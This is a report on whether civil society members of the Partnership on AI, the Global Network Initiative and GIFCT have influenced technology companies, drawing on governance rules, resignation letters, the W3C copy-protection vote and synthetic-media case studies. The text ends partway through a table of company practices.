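# Civil society members in industry-led technology partnerships: evidence of their influence on companies

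## What these partnerships are and how influence could be shown

An industry-led partnership is a standing body that companies founded, mainly fund or control, and that outsiders may join. Technology companies have built several since 2008. Their civil society members are non-profits, human rights groups and academic bodies that belong to the partnership or sit on its board or advisory committee. Such arrangements are usually called multistakeholder, meaning that companies, non-profits, academics, investors or governments share one decision process. Three of these partnerships have run long enough to leave a record. The Partnership on AI works on the responsible use of artificial intelligence, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) on free expression and privacy, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) on terrorist material online. People disagree about whether the civil society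 members changed what the companies did or mainly made the companies look more trustworthy, and the answer may differ among the three.

### The three bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016 to develop best practice for the technology, according to Wikipedia's *Partnership on AI* article. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists seven directors who joined in January 2017, including Tom Gruber, who worked on Siri at Apple, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. Partnership on AI now names about 140 partners, including the American Civil Liberties Union and OpenAI. Leibowicz (2025) notes in *Regulating Reality* that most partners have been civil society organisations from the start, though she writes as an insider who has led the Partnership's work on media. Staff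 bring the partners together to write guidance, which companies follow voluntarily, on subjects such as AI-generated media, AI at work and the safety of powerful models.

GNI is the oldest of these partnerships, dating from 29 October 2008 according to Wikipedia's *Global Network Initiative* article. Its founding principles on freedom of expression and privacy draw on international human rights law. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it with rights groups, academics and investors after US politicians had attacked the companies for helping the Chinese government to censor the web and, in Yahoo's case, to identify a journalist whom a court then jailed. Because of that origin, GNI still focuses on what a company does when a government orders it to remove speech, hand over user data or cut off a network. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) reports that 19 members joined in 2025,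 bringing the total to 125. GNI lobbies governments, runs joint responses to internet shutdowns (Gaza, Iran, Nepal and Tanzania in 2025) and arranges periodic assessments of its member companies, including six in 2025.

GIFCT grew out of government pressure. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman 2025), written by two of its senior staff, describes how the European Commission, the United Nations and individual governments pressed social media companies over propaganda from the Islamic State group (ISIS), while company representatives compared notes in the hallways of the same meetings. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter launched a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images or videos, and in June 2017 they set up GIFCT. When one company adds the hash of a terrorist video, the others can find matches among their own uploads, and each decides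 for itself what to do about them. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Facebook removed some 1.5 million uploads of the video within a day. That autumn the founders announced that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit, which it did in 2020. The founders formed its Operating Board, alongside a new Independent Advisory Committee of civil society and government members. By the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, it had about 2.4 million hashes and 39 member platforms, with Anthropic and TikTok among the newest. X, formerly Twitter, left that year.

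### Seats, votes, money and secrecy

The three bodies differ a good deal in who can vote and whether outsiders review a company's conduct. Most of the points below come from Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, the April 2024 revision of Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter*, and GIFCT's *Governance* page.

| | Partnership on AI | GNI | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Equal numbers of company and non-profit directors | Up to six company, three NGO, two academic and one investor director, plus an independent chair | Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two elected member companies (Discord and Twitch in 2026) |
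| Who votes | All directors, on strategy and on new partners but not on the content of projects | All directors; major decisions need two-thirds of the board and half of each group | Companies only; the Independent Advisory Committee advises |
| Who pays | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% in 2025; non-profits pay no dues | Company dues, nominal dues from other members, foundations, governments | Board companies and, since 2025, compulsory member dues |
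| What is confidential | Bylaws and accounts are available on request; tax returns are online | Whatever a member marks as confidential, and the existence of confidential discussions | The hash database, open only to members that sign an agreement |
| Who checks company conduct | No standing review; companies write case studies of their own practice | An outside assessor, periodically; the board then judges | Staff, against six membership criteria, mainly at entry |

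On paper, GNI gives civil society more power than the other partnerships do. Its board decides whether a company complies with the principles, whether to place it on special review and whether to expel it. Each decision needs two-thirds of the full board, or nine of 13 votes, and at least half of each constituency. The seven directors who do not come from companies therefore need at least three of the six company votes. The companies need the votes of two of the three NGOs, the investor and one of the academics. Two NGO directors voting together can therefore block a finding that a company complies, but they cannot force a finding that it does not.

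Counts of seats on the Global Network Initiative (GNI) board vary because some include alternates, who vote only when a colleague is absent or has a conflict of interest. GNI's *Board of Directors* page lists twelve company representatives and six from civil society, including alternates. Companies hold about half the seats on either count. According to *Filling the governance gap*, a 2016 blog post that compared the boards of multistakeholder bodies, this is unusual because most give each group an equal share.

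The Partnership on AI's board is split almost evenly between companies and non-profits. Its *Our Team* page, which predates some recent changes, lists 18 directors, nine of them from companies such as Apple, Amazon and Meta. The other nine all come from non-profits only if the BBC, a public broadcaster, is counted as one. The Partnership replaced three directors in August 2025, but this did not change the balance much, since DeepMind and IBM kept their places. In 2026 it named the BBC's Jatin Aythora as chair, succeeding Apple's Jerremy Holland. But directors may not decide the substance of any project, a rule that the Partnership presents as a guard against companies dictating results. The rule also prevents civil society directors from using their half of the board to push a recommendation through.

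Funding gives companies more power in some partnerships than in others. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows revenue of $9.02 million in 2024, of which $8.38 million was contributions and grants. The year before, the Partnership spent about $1.5 million more than it took in. Company gifts are legally unearmarked, so a funder cannot pay for a particular programme, but a dissatisfied funder can leave. At GIFCT, which took in $3.76 million in contributions in 2025, the companies on the Operating Board supply the operating budget and hold all the votes.

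Confidentiality matters most to anyone studying the history of these bodies. GNI publishes summaries of its board meetings that name no speakers, and a member that reveals a confidential discussion can lose its place. A rights group that talked a company out of a bad decision in a GNI meeting may not be free to tell anyone. GIFCT, by contrast, has published annual reports from its advisory committee and a reply from the Operating Board, so that advice is far easier to follow up.

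### Influence and the legitimacy effect

Influence here means a change in company conduct that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the civil society members. The legitimacy effect is the credibility a company gains from the presence of those members, whether or not its conduct changes. A partnership can have both effects, and GIFCT may be an example. It offers prospective members a legitimacy effect when it tells them that joining helps by "enhancing a company's credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society". In the same year, by GIFCT's count, six platforms that were working with its membership staff made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency report. GIFCT asks its members to do both. If civil society members helped shape those requirements, a company could gain credibility and change its practice by meeting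 them.

The two effects may depend on each other. A company has little reason to listen to a rights group unless it gains something from the partnership that it could lose if the group left, which is why resignations are informative. But a company probably gains much of the credibility on the day it joins, and civil society members make most of their requests later, when they have already given up much of their bargaining power.

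### A chain of proof

To show influence, and not just activity, a case needs four links:

1. A civil society member asked for something specific.
2. The partnership adopted it, as a rule, a recommendation or a piece of guidance.
3. A company changed its conduct to match.
4. Other causes, such as a new law, press coverage, a staff protest or a rival's move, do not explain the change.

No single kind of evidence covers all four links. Resignation letters are good evidence for the first, because a departing group usually sets out what it had wanted, and they can show where the chain broke. But only disappointed groups write them, so they are poor evidence of how often requests succeeded. A partnership's publications establish the second link but seldom show who proposed a recommendation. Tracked recommendations, where both the advice and the reply are public, cover the first two links with dates,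 and sometimes the third.

Evidence about conduct itself is scarcer. GNI's company assessments cover the third link and are done by an outside assessor, which makes them better evidence than a company's word, but finding a good procedure in place does not show why the company adopted it. Public statements by companies and partnerships are the best evidence of the legitimacy effect but weak evidence of influence, since a company that names a rights group in a press release usually has its own reasons for doing so. Comparisons of members with non-members are the only kind of evidence here that bears on the fourth link across many companies.

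In Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025), its leadership made the typical claim that "we fostered changes in industry practice", and cited case studies in which Adobe, OpenAI and the BBC describe how they apply the Partnership's guidance on synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, video and audio. The second link holds because the guidance exists. The case studies partly support the third, but they do not identify a civil society member who asked for the practice. The fourth link looks doubtful, at least for Adobe. Leibowicz recounts that Adobe, with Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times*, led an effort in 2020 to attach signed information to images about their origin, roughly three years before the Partnership issued its guidance. Adobe may well have done more, or done it better, because of the guidance, but the report's claim is not enough to show this.

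Companies changed their conduct when they began sharing digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist videos through a database that GIFCT now runs. But four companies launched the database more than three years before GIFCT had an advisory committee, and Fink and Saltman attribute it to pressure from governments and to ISIS recruiters moving their targets from one platform to the next. A researcher comparing members with non-members might credit GIFCT with the change, perhaps rightly. That would not show that its civil society members had influence, since companies can change one another's behaviour without outside involvement.

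Law is often the hardest rival explanation to rule out. GIFCT's criteria require regular transparency reports, but so does the European Union's Digital Services Act, for all but the smaller online services. A platform that published its first report in 2025 may have been responding to both. Comparing dates helps, as does comparing countries. If a company extends a practice to places where no law requires it, that is better evidence that something other than the law influenced the company.

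### The counterfactual and the selection effect

The fourth link depends on the counterfactual, which is what a company would have done had the civil society members not taken part. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it. The easiest way is to look at companies that stayed outside the partnership, but this runs into the selection effect, meaning that the two groups may differ because the companies that joined were already different.

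An invented example shows how far the two can distort a result. Suppose five of ten messaging companies join a partnership. Two years later, four of the five members tell users when a government asks for their data, and only one of the five outsiders does, so membership seems to have made a difference of three companies. But three of those four members were notifying users before they joined, and joined partly because the rules required no change from them. Setting aside this selection effect leaves one company, Alder. It began to notify users a year after a rights group on the partnership's board asked for this, so the first three links hold. The group's influence then depends on what Alder would have done without the request. If its lawyers had already scheduled the change for the same month, the group had no influence on it. If they had planned it for two years later, Alder's users got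 notice two years earlier because of the group, which is worth having. If Alder had no such plan, the group can take credit for the whole change.

In a real case, the evidence for choosing between those versions would come from internal plans, the testimony of people who worked at the company, and the conduct of a similar company outside the partnership that faced the same laws and press coverage. Such evidence rarely becomes public, so most findings about influence will be judgements of likelihood. They will be stronger where the request was specific and the change followed soon after, and weaker where the company was already moving in that direction.

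Selection can also make a partnership look less effective than it is. GNI's founding companies joined after a public scandal, and GIFCT's founders were under pressure from several governments. If the companies with the worst problems most need credible partners, members may start out behind non-members and catch up with them. A simple comparison at the end would then show no difference, even though members had changed a good deal. Influence can also mean preventing something, as when a company quietly drops a product after a rights group objects. That leaves no publication to cite, and under a rule like GNI's, the people who know about it may have promised not to discuss it.

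## Resignation letters and refusals to join

Civil society members seldom explain in public what they asked of a company and whether they got it, but some have done so when leaving a partnership. At least four groups have published their reasons for leaving GNI or the Partnership on AI. In 2020 a coalition of 18 groups, including two of those four, refused to apply for seats on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee. Not all of the complaints are about the companies. One group left mainly because American law stopped the companies from speaking openly to it, and another because it thought the partnership had lowered its standards.

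### EFF and the secret orders

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, helped negotiate GNI's principles for two years and joined at its launch in 2008. It resigned on 10 October 2013, four months after newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. According to press reports on those documents, the agency was collecting users' communications from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and others, mostly under orders that barred the companies from acknowledging them.

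EFF (2013) argued that this undid the bargain behind GNI, in which rights groups would describe in confidence the dangers that vulnerable people faced, companies would be frank about how far their systems protected users, and both could then sign the same statements. A company under a secret order could not be frank about this. Danny O'Brien and Jillian York, who signed the letter, did not accuse the companies of bad faith and acknowledged that many people in the industry also disliked the secrecy. But they would no longer sign joint statements that depended on companies' accounts of their own security.

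EFF had the same objection to GNI's company assessments. An assessor can examine only what a company is free to disclose, so a good result from even an independent assessor shows nothing about secret orders. In its press release, EFF called the assessments one of GNI's most significant achievements, but said in the same sentence that it could no longer stand behind their credibility.

EFF also credited GNI with changing companies, the only one of the four departing groups to do so. O'Brien and York wrote that internet companies had become more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance "thanks in great part to initiatives like the GNI". They added that many large companies now published transparency reports, which count the government demands a company receives, and that GNI members expedited human rights cases on their own services. This praise deserves some weight because a departing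 group has little reason to flatter, but EFF had helped to build GNI and hoped to go on working with it, and "initiatives like the GNI" covers more than GNI. Companies can also become more aware of risks without changing their conduct. The remark about expedited cases is the most valuable part because it describes something companies did that outsiders would rarely see, but the letter names no company or case.

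In a friendly reply printed in Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*, GNI thanked EFF, mentioned that it had just admitted six new members and observers, and agreed that government secrecy constrained companies. The two sides largely agreed about the problem but disagreed about whether a rights group should keep lending its name to GNI while the problem lasted.

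EFF's exit probably changed little. The month before EFF resigned, GNI had already asked 21 governments to report on their surveillance demands and to let companies do the same. Three weeks after the resignation, in *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013), GNI welcomed a call for reform that six technology companies, four of them GNI members, had sent to US Senate leaders. Snowden's disclosures are enough to explain both actions. EFF's condition for feeling comfortable in the process again was serious reform of the US surveillance programmes, which GNI could not have delivered. EFF never went back, and its website still lists it as having left in 2013.

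Other groups had stayed out of GNI from the start. European Digital Rights, an association of digital rights groups, discussed joining at its 2010 general assembly and found no support for it. Its director, Joe McNamee, told Computerworld that the association had always doubted GNI's value.

### The good-faith test at GNI

The Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School of Business left GNI because of choices GNI itself had made. The center's directors, Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, had helped set up GNI while they worked at the advocacy group Human Rights First. It is unclear how long the center was a member, because it dated its membership from 2013 in *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), but GNI announced its arrival on 25 September 2014 in *The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights Joins GNI* (2014). The later date would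 make it sixteen months.

In December 2015 GNI's board approved terms for admitting seven telecommunications companies, including Vodafone, Orange and Telefónica, as observers for a year and then as full members from March 2017. Posner and Labowitz resigned over this deal in a letter of 29 January 2016, which the center published as *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (2016). They wanted the telecoms in GNI but objected to promising them membership before GNI had settled what it would require of companies.

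Posner and Labowitz complained mainly about accountability. They wrote that in the spring of 2015 the board had removed every reference to "compliance" from GNI's principles and implementation documents to attract the telecoms. The board would now ask whether a company had committed itself to the principles and was making a good-faith effort to apply them. Posner and Labowitz thought this was no test, because they assumed every member was already doing that much. A company with a sound policy and trained staff could well pass on good faith even if its office in one country regularly handed over data without checking the legal order. A board that had to rule on compliance would find it harder to let that company through.

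Posner and Labowitz's other large complaint was about money. They considered GNI's budget of less than $1 million a year far too small to assess companies, develop good practice and lobby governments. Yet GNI was admitting some of the world's largest companies as observers at a deep discount to what Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had paid as founders. Posner and Labowitz had proposed that the telecoms spend 2016 as observers, with no terms fixed for afterwards, while everyone worked out GNI's purpose, staffing and fees. They reasoned that wanting to join gives a company a reason to accept stricter rules, and that a promise of admission mostly removes that reason. They concluded that the board had "insufficient appetite" for the discussion, though they still believed in GNI's mission and offered to re-engage later.

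GNI does not appear to have answered the letter in public. On the day the center published it, the Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that the telecoms were joining. Another rights group reached the opposite conclusion about the same deal. In the announcement, Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch welcomed the companies and said he looked forward to working with them on accountability.

The center lost on both points. The seven telecoms became full members, as GNI recorded in *GNI Welcomes Freedom Online Coalition Joint Statement on State-Sponsored Network Disruptions*. This was a large change for GNI, which had only five company members at the end of 2016, according to MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studies multistakeholder bodies. The good-faith wording also remained. The 2024–25 edition of Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* still uses it as the test, but adds that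 a company must show "improvement over time", which gives the board something more definite to look for than good intentions.

GNI did revise other parts of the process, and its own account of the test differs from the center's. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* treats the good-faith judgement as a core feature that had stayed the same since the first assessment cycle in 2013 and 2014. However, the digital rights group Access, now Access Now, reported at the time that the first three companies were found to be in compliance with the principles, which fits the center's account better. Anyone could compare GNI's old and new documents and see that the word had disappeared, but it took a member to report that the board had removed it to please the telecoms, and the center is the only source for that claim.

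Human Rights in China (HRIC), a founding member of GNI that had once sat on its board, left in July 2016 after eight years. Its courteous statement leaves the reason unclear. HRIC (2016) wrote that it would put its resources into other ways of dealing with the challenges China poses for companies, including the risk of self-censorship. It credited GNI with valuable work on policy, privacy and surveillance, and with pressing governments for more transparency, but did not claim that companies had changed. It also wrote that "meaningful compliance" with the principles and rigorous use of the accountability framework were more critical than ever. The word "compliance" may have been a deliberate criticism, since the statement came five months after the NYU center's complaint, or the group may simply have been short of staff. GNI seems to have made no public reply, and no later change at GNI can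 be traced to the departure.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. When it joined, it wrote that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. The Partnership had no way to enforce anything on its members, and still has none, so Access Now was likely to be somewhat disappointed.

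Access Now's resignation letter makes two complaints, but only the first is evidence about influence. Access Now did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or had encouraged them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw an "increasingly smaller role" for civil society inside the body. This is direct testimony that the third link, a change in company conduct, was missing. Access Now also complained that the Partnership's publications were of no use to its campaigns. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership would not endorse. Any body that sought agreement between Access Now and companies selling facial recognition would have disappointed it on this point. Access Now did thank the Partnership for a good learning experience and the chance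 to meet others working on AI.

By then the Partnership had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, VentureBeat reported. Even so, Access Now did not think civil society's role was growing.

The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice took a long time, that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years, and that its work with companies should produce results over the following year. This is a fair reply, since the group that resigned had stayed for only one year. Lyons also said that some companies had already made incremental changes, but her examples were weak. The first was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge, overseen by the Partnership, to detect deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio). This doesn't show that either company changed how it treated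 deepfakes on its own services. The second was that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those issues, but she declined to name the companies. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, which makes it hard for outsiders to connect a recommendation with the group that asked for it.

Two member companies, Amazon and Microsoft, did change course on facial recognition, the issue Access Now cared about most. In June 2020, during the mass protests over racial justice, they announced temporary halts to selling the technology to American police. The protests, and the years of campaigning behind them, are a much more plausible cause than the Partnership, which had published an educational guide to facial recognition but taken no position on its use. Some of that campaigning came from Partnership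 members. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and EFF all led or supported bans on facial recognition while they belonged to the Partnership alongside companies that sold it. They may have influenced those companies by pressing city councils and legislatures, but they could have done that without joining.

### Refusing a seat at GIFCT

When GIFCT invited applications for its new Independent Advisory Committee, 18 human rights and civil liberties organisations wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter on 25 February 2020 to say that they would not apply. Human Rights Watch published the full text. A copy from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of groups working on internet rights, lists only 15 signatories, omitting ARTICLE 19, SMEX and WITNESS, which may have signed later.

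The signatories expected the companies to gain credibility from their presence without giving anything for it. Unless GIFCT changed course, they wrote, civil society participation would be "window-dressing for the real threats to human rights posed by GIFCT". They had several grounds for thinking so:

- Governments would sit on the committee and could use it to press companies into removing lawful speech under their own rules, with no court involved.
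- Nobody outside the member companies could see what the hash database represented. Small platforms might remove whatever matched without reviewing it, and satire or evidence of war crimes could disappear along with the propaganda.
- Some non-profits might receive money from governments on the committee, or face surveillance or threats of reprisals from them. They would be less free to speak and would be negotiating from a weaker position.

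They added that governments had previously negotiated directly over GIFCT's future, while civil society had been "a barely consulted afterthought". They demanded a public, independent assessment of GIFCT's risks to human rights, with a plan for reducing them; an outside audit of the material behind the hash database; and more public information about how GIFCT worked.

GIFCT's interim director replied privately on 3 April, but the groups judged that the reply did not address their concerns. In July they wrote again, this time to Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center who had just become GIFCT's first full-time director. They explained that joining would have created "the perception of input" without dealing with the substance. Human Rights Watch counted 15 signatories in its press release, but the letter lists 16. These are the February signatories without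 Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists, and with Rights Watch (UK) under its new name, Rights and Security International.

None of them joined the committee, whose 21 members GIFCT (2020) announced on 23 June. Seven were national governments, one was a department of the European Union, one was a United Nations counter-terrorism office and six were university institutes. The July letter described the committee as made up almost entirely of government officials and academics, which was a slight exaggeration. The other six members included the Hewlett Foundation and the Inclusive Aotearoa Collective, a New Zealand group whose leader, Anjum Rahman, said she hoped to represent civil society strongly. But the large international rights organisations were missing, and they are missing from the current list too. GIFCT now names ten civil society members, nine of whom sit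 as individuals rather than for an organisation.

Despite the refusal, some signatories joined GIFCT's working groups, because GIFCT was becoming important enough to threaten human rights and they had expertise to offer. In the working groups, they could advise on particular subjects without appearing to endorse how GIFCT was run.

One of the demands was at least largely met when GIFCT commissioned an independent human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, published in July 2021, the work ran from December 2020 to May 2021, and GIFCT paid for it while BSR kept editorial control. This is the best candidate for influence among all the exits and refusals, because the request was specific and public and the work began ten months later. However, GIFCT had just become an independent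 non-profit with a new director, and it might have commissioned such a review anyway. The evidence also concerns GIFCT's conduct, not that of its member companies.

BSR, the assessor, later supported part of the groups' case. Its *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* concluded that a board made up only of the four founding companies was not sustainable, and recommended that GIFCT consider sharing decisions with other stakeholders after two years. GIFCT has since added only elected member companies to the Operating Board, and the hash database is still closed to outsiders. The refusals did not give these groups any power over GIFCT's decisions, though a seat on a purely advisory committee would have given them little.

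### The vote at the World Wide Web Consortium

An advisory seat is a weak position, but EFF also lost at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, even though it had a vote there. W3C was not an industry-led partnership in the sense used here, since three universities and a European research consortium hosted it at the time and its more than 400 members were very mixed. But non-profits and large companies made its decisions together, and the record is unusually complete.

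The dispute was about copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM). Encrypted Media Extensions is a programming interface that lets a web page pass encrypted video to a separate decryption component, so that a film plays in the browser without a plug-in. The component is usually proprietary and closed to inspection. American and European laws forbid bypassing this protection, even for otherwise lawful purposes such as looking for security flaws or adding descriptions for blind viewers. EFF thought W3C should not be involved. It became a full member in May 2013 to say so, and its first act was to file a formal objection, as The Register's *EFF files objections with W3C decrying addition of DRM to HTML5* (2013) reported.

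When the objection failed, EFF offered a compromise. It would stop opposing the standard if W3C's members agreed to a covenant not to use the anti-bypassing laws against anyone unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Film companies could still have sued pirates, but not a researcher who had done nothing else wrong. According to EFF, members from many sectors supported the idea, but W3C's leadership turned it down and suggested a non-binding discussion group. In July 2017 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the remaining objections and approved the standard. EFF then filed the first appeal ever made against a W3C director's decision.

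W3C (2017) recorded that 108 of the 185 voting members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. For opponents to outnumber supporters, 26 of the 108 would have had to change sides. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day, after a little over four years as a full member.

The vote did not show how much support the covenant had. In its appeal, EFF had asked W3C to poll the members on whether to negotiate a covenant before approving the standard, but the members voted on the director's decision instead. Some of the 108 might have supported both the standard and the covenant. Outsiders also can't tell whether the vote split companies from non-profits, because W3C kept the individual votes secret, a decision criticized in Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017). EFF could vote but did not control the question,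 and a civil society director could be in the same position at a partnership where companies draft the agenda.

W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the critics had raised valid points about security, privacy and accessibility in early drafts, and that the working group had improved the specification as a result. If so, EFF and its allies changed a technical standard followed by browsers with hundreds of millions of users, though they lost the argument they cared about. But Jaffe was defending a decision that had just led a prominent member to resign, and he gave no example of a changed clause. After the resignation, the standard remained in place without a covenant, and EFF said it would keep fighting the underlying laws in court and in legislatures.

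### Quieter departures since 2021

No civil society group appears to have left any of the three partnerships in public protest since Access Now did, though members have left less visibly. In GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), the committee's leaders reported that some members had left and that others had to leave because they did not take part or attend meetings. They attributed civil society members' low engagement partly to limited capacity, and wrote that these members tended to lose motivation when the Operating Board was slow to respond or did not make clear what had become of their advice.

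This suggests that counting resignation letters will understate discontent. A large organisation with a press office can publicise its exit, while a group with two staff may stop attending, and the committee then removes it for inactivity. A reader of the membership list could not tell whether that group was dissatisfied or busy.

The committee's chair, Ghayda Hassan, left in June 2025 because her term had ended, not in protest, and GIFCT thanked her warmly in *A Thank-You Note to IAC Chair Ghayda Hassan* (2025). That October, GIFCT (2025) announced Jonathan Russell, her former vice-chair, as her successor. Russell works for the non-profit Violence Prevention Network and previously worked on terrorism prevention at Meta. His experience may make companies more willing to listen to the committee, but the groups that refused to join in 2020 might see it as another reason to doubt the committee's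 independence.

### Members who stayed

Most members never write a resignation letter. Two groups left GNI in 2016, but by MSI Integrity's count it still had 11 civil society and 13 academic members at the end of the year. The loss was noticeable but small. The groups that left cannot speak for the 24 that remained, some of which may have been getting results that GNI's confidentiality rules stopped them from describing.

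A few of the members that stayed defended GNI in public. Human Rights First (2014) praised GNI's January 2014 report on its first assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as a major step in protecting users' privacy, three months after EFF had disowned those assessments. Human Rights First had a stake in the process as a GNI board member, but Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* was also favourable. In October 2018 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried a commentary that credited GNI with "tangible, if quiet" improvements in company policy, such as human rights impact assessments, staff training and clear rules on giving data to the police. The passage the Centre reprinted does not connect any of these to a particular company or to a request from a rights group. Praise of this kind has the opposite weakness to a resignation letter, since the people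 offering it have reason to believe their time was well spent.

The letters are limited as evidence because many involve the same few organisations. EFF and Access Now account for three of the five resignations described here, and both signed the letters to GIFCT. But they and Human Rights Watch were selective about working with companies, not hostile to it in general, so the exits are still some evidence about the particular partnerships concerned.

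| | GNI | Partnership on AI | GIFCT's advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Left in 2013 after five years | Still a member in October 2020 | Refused to apply |
| Access Now | Praised the first assessments in 2014 | Left in 2020 after about a year | Refused to apply |
| Human Rights Watch | Welcomed the telecoms in 2016 | Still a member in October 2020 | Refused to apply |

All three organisations refused to join GIFCT, where companies held every vote, governments sat on the committee and the database was closed. They made different choices about the other two partnerships. They seem to have judged each partnership on its terms, which were worst at GIFCT, but three organisations are too few to establish a general rule.

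## What the Partnership on AI published and which companies used it

When Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020, it complained that the member companies had not changed. The Partnership's publications are the natural place to test that complaint, though few of them could have committed a company to anything. They divide into research, guidance and commitments that companies signed. In its review of 2025, Partnership on AI lists eleven pieces of work, none of them a text that companies signed. Four are research reports, on subjects such as how large businesses use AI. Three are guidance or practical tools, including one on collecting demographic data. Two draw on case studies, one announces a new programme, and one concerns the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

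The main exception is the Synthetic Media Framework, which the Partnership launched in February 2023. Its supporters agreed to join a group to discuss it, to attend one or two meetings in 2023 and to publish a case study every year, but they did not have to follow the framework.

### Who wrote the Synthetic Media Framework

Partnership on AI's Framework, whose full title is *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, includes an account of its drafting. The work took a year from January 2022 and involved more than 50 organisations, including start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations and rights groups. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and the public could send comments. The Partnership deliberately limited policymakers' involvement and describes itself as "the primary arbiter of the Framework's language". The account does not record which group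 proposed which clause.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, helped draft the Framework from the start, according to its *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023). It contributed what it had heard at workshops with at-risk communities in Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A small sign of its involvement is the Framework's link to *Just Joking*, a report on satire and deepfakes by WITNESS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. WITNESS also warned that the Framework could not replace legislation or companies' internal rules.

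### What the Partnership asks of companies

The Framework has separate recommendations for builders of the technology, creators of synthetic media and those who distribute it. The Partnership distinguishes direct disclosure signals, such as a label that viewers can see, from indirect ones, such as signed data inside the file. Under the Framework, builders should make "best efforts" to embed indirect signals. Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially where knowing about them would change how the audience perceives the content. Platforms should disclose synthetic content when they confidently detect it.

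The recommendations on consent are narrower. Creators should explain how they obtained informed consent from the people they depict, except in "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive" work. Publishers that choose what they carry, such as broadcasters, should make sure the people depicted have consented. The Partnership gives no consent recommendations to builders or to platforms that host user uploads.

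The Partnership likens the Framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and does not audit or certify anyone. Compliance would be hard to audit anyway, because almost any company could argue that it had met standards like "best efforts" and "reasonable technical methods".

### The 18 supporters and their case studies

Meedan, a non-profit whose software fact-checkers use, lists the supporters at launch as Adobe, Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, the start-ups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and WITNESS. WITNESS was the only civil society group among these ten. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023 (Axios, *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"*, 2023), and Google also joined. The last five were Truepic, which makes tools for authenticating images, Meedan itself, Code for Africa, the child safety group Thorn, and Stanford University's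 institute for human-centred AI.

That makes eleven companies, two broadcasters and five civil society members. Amazon and IBM, which helped found the Partnership, are not among them. Seven of the 18, including Bumble, Synthesia and TikTok, were not on the Partnership's list of partners for 2025, so the Framework attracted some companies from outside the membership. TikTok began sponsoring the Partnership only in November 2025, according to TikTok (2025).

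Between March 2024 and 2025, each supporter delivered one case study, although the terms called for one a year. The five civil society members mostly examined other people's conduct. Code for Africa, for example, wrote about a South African party's election advertisement showing an AI-generated burning flag. The evidence on adoption therefore comes from the 13 companies and broadcasters, which wrote about themselves and largely chose their own subjects.

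Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) analyzes the first eleven cases, one of them by the Partnership's own staff. In it, staff acknowledged that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation. Staff could not force anyone to follow the guidance, but they could insist on a case study, and they hoped civil society would use the material to hold companies to account. Staff also had to push for more detail.

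### Practices from before and after the Framework

The table covers six companies. The practices come from two collections of summaries, Partnership on AI's *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery* and its companion, *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. Two of the dates come from a Fortune report on AI labels (2024).

| Company | Practice it reported | When it began | Another likely cause |
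|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Visible and embedded disclosure in its Firefly image generator | Firefly is newer, but Adobe's work on signed image data dates from 2020 | Its own earlier programme |
| Microsoft | Details on LinkedIn about an image's origin | It also helped to lead the 2020 effort | Its own earlier programme |
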